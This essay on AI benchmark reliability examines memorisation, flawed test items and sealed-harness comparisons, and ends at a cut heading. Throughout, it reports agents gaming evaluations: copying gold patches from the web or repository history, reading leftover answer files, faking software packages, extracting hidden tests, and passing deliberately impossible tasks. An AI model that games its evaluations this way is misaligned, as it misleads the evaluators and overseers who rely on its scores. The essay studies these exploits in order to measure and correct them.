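Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, 13.1 points above Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic tested whether memorisation explained the score. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the model being tested had memorised the gold patch. The comparison looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every item on which any attempt by any model looked suspicious.

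At its main setting, this removed 8–15% of the items in each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview also kept a large lead at stricter and looser settings, and it had improved on private benchmarks that were not in any training data. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

Mythos Preview still showed signs of memorisation. In one case, it worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original solution and reproduced its helper functions exactly. When Anthropic put the suspicious items back, the older models' scores fell but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic says this would be consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder items.

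The screening is good evidence that wholesale copying did not produce the lead. It is weaker evidence that the model passed the flawed items without memorization, because a model may need to remember only one function name to pass them. If the rest of the patch is original, the auditor has little reason to suspect memorization.

Some of the lead must have come from flawed items. Mythos Preview passed about 65 more items than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 passed 31 flawed items, as GPT-5.2 did, it had about 45 sound items left to solve. Even if Mythos Preview solved all of those, the other 20 or so items in its lead must have been flawed. Anthropic's results don't show whether Mythos Preview remembered what the flawed items required or was better at working it out.

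Seeing the answers in training does not always raise a model's score. CharXiv Reasoning is a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of its questions and answers in Mythos Preview's training data. Anthropic therefore changed 100 of the questions to have different answers but about the same difficulty. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the changed questions than on the originals, so memorization probably contributed little to the scores.

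On BrowseComp, where models are supposed to search the web, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of questions correctly with no web access and no separate reasoning. Some of its answers included long deductions, and counting only the short ones gave 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. For MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, Anthropic found many of the images in the training data but had no fair way to measure the effect, so it left the score out of its report.

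### Tests that accept wrong repairs

OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find items with the opposite flaw, where the tests are so weak that an incorrect repair passes. This is because models usually pass such items, and OpenAI had selected items that o3 often failed. Weak tests inflate scores without lowering the ceiling, and the affected items are more likely to be among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

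To find these items, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches that might still pass the tests. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 of the 49 Verified items sampled. Rajan then compared the pass rates of 134 models and agents submitted to the benchmark on the 14 items with weak tests and on the other 35. Among items that human developers had rated equally difficult, the pass rate was 14.14 percentage points higher on those with weak tests (95% confidence interval 11.80–16.48). The difference was in the same direction for 123 of the 134 submissions.

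The narrow interval makes this result look more certain than it is. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 items, so more submissions wouldn't reduce the risk that the 14 items happened to be easier. For example, if the items' average pass rates have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the difference between the 14 items and the other 35 is about 11 points, and a 14-point gap could easily be chance. Agreement among the submissions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an unusually easy set of items would raise nearly all of their scores.

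More precise difficulty ratings might also explain more of the gap. Rajan's adjustment for the existing ratings reduced it by almost half, from 25.64 points. Small, simple repairs may have fewer tests, so the same items would be both easier to solve and easier to game. All 14 items with weak tests come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and Astropy.

Rajan interprets the gap as evidence that models produce wrong patches that pass, but the comparison only counts passes and doesn't identify wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which Rajan cites, checked this more directly by strengthening the tests for Verified. The new tests rejected 19.71% of the patches that had passed the old ones. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review patches that had passed. The maintainers would not have merged many of them, although maintainers can reject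 a working patch for other reasons, such as poor style.

Flaws that help models also affected the original SWE-bench, when scores were much lower. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) summarises two earlier audits, which found that many successful repairs involved leaked solutions or weak tests. Pass rates fell by more than half once the auditors filtered these out. Some leaks remain in Verified. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), several issues describe the gold patch in full, including which files to change, so the model only has to follow instructions. Models can pass these items early, so few of them are among the last unsolved items.

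### Broken items in other benchmarks

Audits of other benchmarks have found very different rates of broken items. In ProgramBench, models must rebuild a program without seeing its code. The original program fails more than a tenth of the hidden tests in 34 of the 200 tasks (17%), and Anthropic dropped those tasks before reporting a score. It also dropped 16 of 1,251 tasks (about 1%) from a benchmark of legal work because of defects in the data.

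The kind of flaw varies too. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Of the 166 errors that reviewers found in a sample, 134 were reference queries, the benchmark's official answers, that did not answer the question correctly. Only 14 were ambiguous questions.

In a small collection of statistics exams, most of the questions that models still failed were sound. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answers in the official key for a high-school exam. The other questions with scores near zero were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models couldn't see. This check could not have found errors in questions that most models were marked correct on, so two is the minimum number of wrong answers in the keys.

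Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, shows that time limits can hold scores down as well. When Anthropic reran Claude Mythos Preview with corrected tasks and about four times as much time, its score rose from 82% to 92.1%. So more than half of the apparent room for improvement came from the test conditions. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

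Models sometimes pass a benchmark's broken items. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned documents that models sort by type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that the set's labelling errors are frequent and follow the same patterns in the training and test data. Models trained on the set learn to make the same errors confidently. They can therefore be marked correct on mislabelled items, so checking only the items they fail would miss many of the errors.

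Careful selection can also keep broken items out of a hard benchmark. For ImageNet-A, people chose clear photographs of single objects from pictures that a classifier had got wrong. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. Many doubtful images were also removed from ImageNet-Hard, yet 32% of its pictures from ImageNet still have no correct label.

When Guo rescored models on that part of ImageNet-Hard with the corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point, and none of the top ten moved more than two places. So a benchmark with many broken items can still rank models fairly well if the flaws don't favour some models much more than others. Contamination makes such an advantage more likely, because models differ in which answers they have memorised.

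On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the leading scores stopped rising at around 94%. Anthropic listed Claude Mythos Preview at 94.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3%, and later reported 94.1% for Mythos 5. Each model misses only 11 or 12 questions, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the remaining questions are very hard or have errors in their answer key. Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated and plans to stop reporting it for future models.

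## How much of a top score can come from exploits?

Running a model once with exploits available and once with them blocked shows how much the exploits add to its score. The coding company Cursor made this comparison in June 2026 with two versions of SWE-bench.

### Cursor's open and sealed runs

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain explains that Cursor first had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor could see the issue and everything the agent had done, but not whether the patch had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

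In 57% of all runs, the agent found the accepted pull request or the repaired file online and copied the repair almost word for word. In 9%, it took the repair from the project's stored history. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed later history from their environments, but Cursor was using older copies. One agent found a web page that contained both the hidden tests and the gold patch.

Agents sometimes got the idea of looking up a fix from something in their environment. In one item from SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, using the copy installed on its machine. That copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and became more inclined to look for the fix than to write one.

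Cursor then built a sealed harness. It replaced each project's history with a single snapshot, restored the original only for scoring, and blocked internet access except to approved sites that supply software packages. On Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The seal may have caused part of these falls by making legitimate work harder, such as reading documentation. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing on either benchmark, which suggests that this effect is small, though newer models may use the web more. The seal also can't remove answers that a model memorised in training, so the sealed scores may still be too high. The gaps also depend on the instructions. Jain reports that attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

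### How much of the progress disappears?

Cursor published Multilingual scores for 18 combinations of model and effort setting. The table below shows six of them, each at the highest effort Cursor listed for that model. The last column gives an estimate of h, the share of otherwise failed items that the model passed through exploits. It is calculated from the earlier formula, S = G + (1 − G)h, with the sealed score as G and the open score as S.

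| Model | Open | Sealed | Fall in points | Estimated h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 13% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 27% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the open score rises by 14.8 points and the sealed score by only 6.0. About 8.9 points of the open-score gain, or 60%, disappear when Cursor blocks the exploits.

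The later model loses a larger share of its gain in the sealed harness. Opus 4.7 gained 8.5 points over Opus 4.6 in the open harness and 4.4 in the sealed one, so about half of its gain disappears. Opus 4.8 gained another 6.4 points in the open harness but only 1.6 in the sealed one, a loss of three quarters. This is what we would expect from the argument about late distortion, in which h rises steeply while honest progress slows. But Multilingual has only 300 items, so 1.6 points is about five items and the three-quarters figure is very uncertain.

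The open harness also overstates the benefit of extra effort. Moving Opus 4.8 from its lowest effort setting to its highest adds 11.7 points in the open harness and 7.7 in the sealed one, so about a third of the apparent benefit came from access to the answers.

OpenAI's models don't show the same escalation. Their gaps on Multilingual range from 1.1 to 3.8 points, and GPT-5.5 has a slightly smaller gap than GPT-5.4 at the same effort. That pair is weak evidence on whether exploits increase with ability, because GPT-5.5 also scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 in the sealed harness. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are a better comparison because their sealed scores are within a point of each other. GPT-5.4 gained 3.8 points from the open harness, while Opus 4.6 gained 0.3. As on Thaman's tasks, models of similar ability can differ in how much they use exploits.

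Such differences can change the ranking. Composer 2.5 comes ninth of the 18 in the open harness and last in the sealed one. It beats Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with the exploits available and trails it by 4.5 without them.

### Most of the copied answers were to solvable items

The audit and the two scores on Pro appear inconsistent. If the agent copied the repair in 63% of its successes and succeeded on 87.1% of items, copied repairs account for about 55 points of the score. Yet blocking the exploits lowered the score by only 14 points.

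This is probably because Opus 4.8 could have solved most of those items anyway. If all 14 lost points came from items with copied repairs, and no other results changed, the model solved about three quarters of those items when it had to work them out.

Cursor published only total scores for the sealed run, so some of the other results may have changed too. Even in the most extreme case, where the sealed model passed every item it had failed in the open run, its sealed score would require it to have solved just over half of the items for which it had copied the repair.

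*SWE-Bench Pro V2* found a similar proportion by tracking individual tasks. A frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them (68%). The other 114 would be worth 15.6 points on the full benchmark, close to the drop Cursor measured.

Evaluators who count every copied success in an agent's log as a failure can therefore underestimate the agent. If Cursor had done this, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32%, far below the 73% it achieved in the sealed harness. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, used this kind of subtraction. Across 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% after subtracting the passes that involved cheating. The models obtained those 15.4 points by cheating, but they might have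 been able to earn many of them honestly.

Opus 4.8 often copied answers to problems it could solve, whereas the models in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tried to recover answers mainly on the hardest problems. Gui gave models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, first by searching the project's history and then with more specialised methods. If Opus 4.8 had copied only when it was stuck, it would have lost nearly all of the 55 points once the exploits were blocked.

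### Why Composer lost more than Opus

Composer's score on Pro fell by 20.7 points and Opus 4.8's by 14.1, even though Opus had the higher score. This seems to contradict the idea that exploits matter most at the top.

Composer gained more from the exploits than Opus because it had more failures to turn into passes. In the sealed harness, Composer failed 46% of the items and Opus failed 27%. With the exploits available, Composer passed about 45% of the items it would otherwise have failed, and Opus passed about 52%.

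Broken items probably contributed to both falls. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro's items are broken. If ability alone can't pass any of them, the highest score a model could earn honestly is near 70%. Opus 4.8's open score is 17 points above that limit, and its sealed score is 3 points above it. A copied gold patch passes broken items too, so some of the 14 points that Opus lost may have been impossible to earn honestly. The 3 points still above the limit could come from memorised repairs, lucky guesses or items that are less broken than OpenAI thought.

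Cursor has an interest in these results. It sells a coding model that competes with some of those it tested, and it recommends benchmarks built from non-public code, such as its own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest fall on Pro, and Jain writes that Cursor does not treat Composer's ordinary Pro score as reliable.

### A second comparison on SWE-Bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar fall with a different design. They ran seven models under three conditions. The first was the ordinary Pro environment. The second removed the stored history, hid leftover test and answer files, disguised the items' identifiers and blocked code-hosting websites. The third kept these protections and also corrected 102 of the 731 items, mostly ones with tests that were too narrow.

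According to Daniel Vaughan's summary of *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, the score of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fell by 21.48 points when the team blocked the exploits, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by less than one point. The table adds both models' scores to Cursor's results on Pro.

| Model | Open | Exploits blocked | Fall in points | Estimated h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Cursor) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 52% |
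| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 (*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*) | 78.8% | 57.3% | 21.5 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*) | 50.0% | 49.1% | 0.9 | 2% |

In the ordinary environment, GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 28.8 points. With the exploits blocked, it still led, but by only 8.2 points, so more than 70% of the apparent difference disappeared.

Correcting the 102 items had a much smaller effect, raising GLM-5.2's score by 2.2 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 0.8. Cursor's comparison could not separate the effect of broken items from that of exploits, because it left the items unchanged. But Zheng and colleagues corrected only about half as many items as OpenAI's estimate suggests are broken, so a more thorough repair might have raised the scores further.

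The studies found the most detailed evidence of cheating in two models, which used different methods. Opus 4.8 mostly searched the web. GLM-5.2 read answer files left in its environment for 103 items and retrieved answers from code-hosting sites for 49, so blocking only the internet would not have prevented most of its known exploits.

Zheng and colleagues also found that blocking the exploits turned 186 of GLM-5.2's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. (These counts don't quite match the scores, since a net loss of 171 items would be 23.4 points.) If random variation between runs had caused most of the changes, there would have been about as many in each direction. Even if all 152 known cases of copying were among the lost passes, the other 34 would need a different explanation, such as chance, undetected copying, or protections that interfered with honest work.

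The studies also restricted internet access differently. Cursor allowed only approved sites, while Zheng and colleagues blocked a list of forbidden ones. Such a list can miss sources. Poolside's agents, for example, turned to web archives when the company blocked GitHub. Some of GLM-5.2's 57.3% may therefore still come from copied answers.

Even a model with no internet access can find exploits. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes agents that could not download a required software package and made a fake one instead. Their work passed when graded in the agent's own environment but failed when the patch was graded in a clean copy.

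The same team found much less copying in a newer Anthropic model. With the internet open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, or 5%, and downloaded the project's own code in 25. Cursor's auditor had found Opus 4.8 copying from the web in 57% of its runs. The team had repaired many of the items and used a different setup, so the model's training may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the steep rise in h from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 need not continue with each new model.

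### METR's time horizon

Exploits can't raise a percentage score above 100%, but METR's best-known measure has no such limit. It estimates how long the tasks an AI model completes would take a skilled person.

METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It takes tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and, where it can, pays professionals to complete them under timed conditions. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, P, to the time t that the task takes a person:

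P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. The slope, β, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, plus a slope that can differ between models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model succeeds half the time on each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

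When METR's reviewers confirm that a successful run involved cheating, its standard practice is to count the run as a failure.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, this practice made an enormous difference. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

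| How METR treated the runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard practice | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Assuming a 40-hour work week, the estimates range from less than a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. The upper limit of the middle estimate is 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

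Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol would have failed every time without the exploits. That is probably too harsh, since Opus 4.8 could solve on its own most of the SWE-Bench Pro items for which it had copied the repair. Counting them as successes is probably too generous, because it assumes that Sol would have succeeded every time.

Dropping the runs is a compromise that assumes Sol would have done as well in them as in the runs that remain. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about Sol's ability. The curve therefore extends beyond the remaining data, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

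METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and it relied on other evidence to judge Sol's abilities. A rerun with the exploits blocked, like Cursor's, would have replaced these assumptions with data.

### How a few long tasks magnify the effect

The way METR scored cheating made much less difference for an earlier OpenAI model. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, an AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, so the higher estimate was only 1.4 times the lower one.

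Sol cheated more often, which explains part of the contrast. But its estimates also fall in a range where METR has very few tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. None takes more than 30 hours.

Solving METR's formula for H shows why this matters:

H = t × (P / (1 − P))^(1/β)

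Suppose that the estimate depended only on five tasks of exactly 16 hours each, and that the slope β is 0.6, roughly what METR's published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The estimated horizon would then be:

| Tasks passed out of five | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 hours |
| 2 | 8 hours |
| 3 | 31 hours |
| 4 | 161 hours |
| 5 | no upper limit |

A model that honestly passes two of these tasks and cheats on two others would have a horizon of 8 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and 161 hours if METR counted it as success. If it cheated on all three others, the higher estimate would have no limit. With 50 tasks of this length instead of five, one more pass would matter far less. Going from 30 to 31 passes would raise the horizon only from 31 to 36 hours.

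METR's real estimates also use the shorter tasks, which limits how much the estimates can vary, but strong models pass nearly all of those tasks. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical essay from April 2026, points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take a person less than four minutes. These tasks add almost no information about whether its horizon is 10 hours or 20. A METR researcher agreed in a reply that the suite could no longer measure Opus 4.6's horizon accurately.

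The short tasks can even distort the estimate. METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, then recalculated it as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell to 9 hours, although this hypothetical model was better than the real one. The real model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve less steep, which raised its predicted success rate on very long tasks.

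Honest results on a few tasks can also cause large swings. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model had done especially well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

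The task lengths are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more were timed with people. The rest rely on estimates, and METR's later analysis suggests that about one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. A cheating run on a task labelled as 16 hours could therefore raise the horizon a lot even if a person would need much less time.

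Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Sol's standard estimate of 11.3 hours is below that limit, but its confidence interval extends well past it, and the other two estimates are above it. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the full title, METR adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original.

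## Does the distortion really wait until the top of the range?

Benchmark scores can be distorted well below the top of the range. Cursor and METR found large distortions in some of the strongest models available, which fits the idea that benchmarks mislead mainly near the top. But Poolside's suspicious jump started from a score of about 44%, and the models in Kouremetis's cybersecurity study passed only 41.5% of tasks on average. Of those passes, 37.1% involved cheating, and the worst-affected model passed about five times as many tasks as it solved without cheating. Scores can also mislead when no model cheats.

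### Answering without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer multiple-choice questions from the answer options alone. If a benchmark had a separate training set, they used that. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

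The last column below estimates how many answers the options gave away, assuming that the model guessed at random on the rest.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only | Answers given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
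| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options per question from four to ten, using a language model to write the extra wrong ones. This made random guesses less likely to be right, but the options alone revealed about a third of the answers, compared with a fifth on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the growing use of AI-written options makes the problem worse.

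Filtering out the questions that current models can answer from the options alone may not help for long. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Untrained models that see only the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but after training, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Even a private test set could have this weakness if its wrong options were written in the same way.

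These figures show how much a model could gain from the shortcut, but not how much released models actually gain. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown just the answer options, and a model that can also see the question may not use the shortcut at all.

But multiple-choice scores can overstate what a middling model can do, because recognising a correct answer is a different skill from producing one. Chandak and colleagues gave another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, difficult mathematics problems with and without answer options. It solved about half of them without options and scored much higher with them. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the multiple-choice results agreed with the model's true performance at only 0.26. In 85% of the mismatches, the model received undeserved credit on the multiple-choice version.

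### Answering without the image

Image benchmarks have a similar weakness. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, without seeing the images. They also compared three sizes of another model and found that moving to a larger language model raised its MMMU score more than turning on its vision did. A developer could therefore raise a model's score a lot on this test of image understanding by improving its general knowledge.

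On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, the shortcut lies in the pattern of the answers. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions that followed the same templates but concerned other scenes, then tested it with and without the videos:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
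| With the video | 36.7% | 57.1% | 20.4 points |
| Without the video | 25.9% | 44.7% | 18.8 points |

The model gained almost as much without the videos as with them. This doesn't prove that the shortcut produced nearly all of the gain with video, because the model might have learned to get some answers from the video that it could also have guessed. But the advantage from having the video grew by only 1.6 points.

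The researchers then removed the 54% of questions with the most predictable answers. The trained model's advantage from watching the video rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. The shortcut had therefore hidden some of the difference that the benchmark was supposed to measure, even though the model scored below 60%.

These studies show that scores in the low and middle range can be distorted too. But if every model uses a shortcut to answer the same share of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, the inflated scores still rank the models correctly and reflect most of any real gain. Gains become misleading when a model learns to use the shortcut better than its predecessor, as the model trained for VSI-Bench did.

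### A launch score of zero

Benchmark makers can also exaggerate early progress through their choice of items. Many try to make scores as low as possible at launch, as Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, has advised. An easy way is to run a leading model and throw away every item it solves.

Goel, writing as shash42, gives an example in which the leading model solves 70% of the candidate items. The benchmark's makers keep the other 30% and announce that the best model scores 0%. A second model that is equally good but makes its errors independently should score 70% on the remaining items. The leaderboard would show a gain of 70 points with no progress in ability.

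Let p be the chance that a model of this ability passes a particular item. The makers keep the item if the first model fails it, which has a probability of 1 − p. The second model's expected score on the items they keep is then:

average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

The result depends on how much luck there is in each item. The following examples all start with 1,000 items, of which the first model solves 700:

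| Chance of passing | Items kept | Second model's expected passes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 100% on 600 items, 50% on 200 and 0% on 200 | 300 | 50 | 17% |
| 100% on 700 items and 0% on 300 | 300 | 0 | 0% |

Goel admits that the independence assumption is unrealistic. Models tend to fail the same items, and the 70% that the makers removed may have been easier. So the true effect is probably much smaller than 70 points, but even a rise from 0% to 17% would look like a breakthrough.

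This is an exception to the idea that scores are most informative early on, because the distortion is greatest in the first comparison after launch. It mainly affects comparisons with the model that the makers used as a filter. Comparisons between two later models aren't distorted in this way unless one of them shares the filter model's particular weaknesses. Evaluators can estimate the effect by testing a second model of similar ability before launch. Rerunning the filter model is less useful because it would show only how much luck affected that model's results.

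SWE-bench's low starting point had a different cause, since its makers didn't remove the items that a model could solve.

### High scores that survive a new test

Scores can also remain trustworthy after years of competition. When Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Gains on the old images came with larger gains on the new ones. If the newest classifiers had mainly adapted to the old test set, we would expect their gains to be smaller on the new images.

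Some recent language models have passed similar checks, such as Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor's sealed harness and Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's altered chart questions.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that, in general, rankings are more reliable than scores. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they have driven progress despite being fundamentally broken. He argues that a model's exact accuracy matters less than its rank because people mostly use public benchmarks to choose between models.

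Hardt also co-authored Chandak and colleagues' study, which limits this argument. When 17 models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, the rankings changed considerably. A version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 fell well down the order on MMLU-Pro, for example, while several chat models moved up. The two findings are compatible because Recht and colleagues changed the images but kept the task, while Chandak and colleagues changed the task itself. A ranking may hold for new questions of the same kind and still be a poor guide to how well the models perform in everyday use.

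For AI agents, the ranking also depends on how much each one exploits the harness. An image classifier can't look up the label, but in the SWE-Bench Pro comparisons, models used exploits to pass an estimated 2% to 52% of the items they would otherwise have failed. A model that solves 80% of the items and passes 2% of the rest through exploits scores 80.4%. A rival that solves only 61% but passes half of the rest through exploits scores 80.5%.

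Large differences in exploit use don't always change the ranking. GLM-5.2 stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro after the exploits were removed, although its lead was much smaller. But on Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell behind models it had beaten when the exploits were available. Hardt's argument is therefore much stronger for agents that run in a sealed harness or use exploits about equally often than for agents in general.

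### Do stronger models cheat more?

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter writes in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that models seem to cheat more as they become larger and more sophisticated. His main evidence is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the study of deliberately impossible tasks that NIST also cites.

Zhong and colleagues changed the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench so that they contradicted the task descriptions. For instance, one task asks for a function that counts certain numbers, and its altered test expects 3 when the correct answer is 2. The researchers told the models to follow the description, so any model that passed must have cheated.

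More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one of the sets based on SWE-bench. Claude models were the exception, as the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

The conditions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On LiveCodeBench items with the same kind of alteration, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. In another LiveCodeBench set, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. In a second SWE-bench set, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and ask for human help. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero.

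A weak model that tries to cheat but fails also counts as honest in this study. Some of the rise in measured cheating with capability may therefore reflect greater skill at cheating rather than a greater inclination to cheat.

*SpecBench* found the opposite pattern, in which stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden tests. But most of that gap didn't come from deliberate cheating. In one task, agents had to build a database program. The visible tests checked each type of command separately, and the hidden tests combined several commands in a single request. One agent passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts it had built worked alone but not together. A weaker programmer is more likely to make this mistake, whether or not it is more inclined to cheat.

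Even a compiler developed under human supervision did better on *SpecBench*'s visible tests (97.8%) than on its hidden ones (83.3%). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it using a different, widely used set of tests. The compiler's main fault was that it accepted invalid programs, which those tests had never checked.

The two studies also differ in how many chances each model has to use shortcuts. On an impossible task, no model can succeed honestly, so the pass rate is h. In *SpecBench*, weaker models have more honest failures that a shortcut can hide, so their gap can be larger even when their h is lower. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Composer 2.5 had a lower h than Opus 4.8 but a larger gap.

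### The December 2026 tracker

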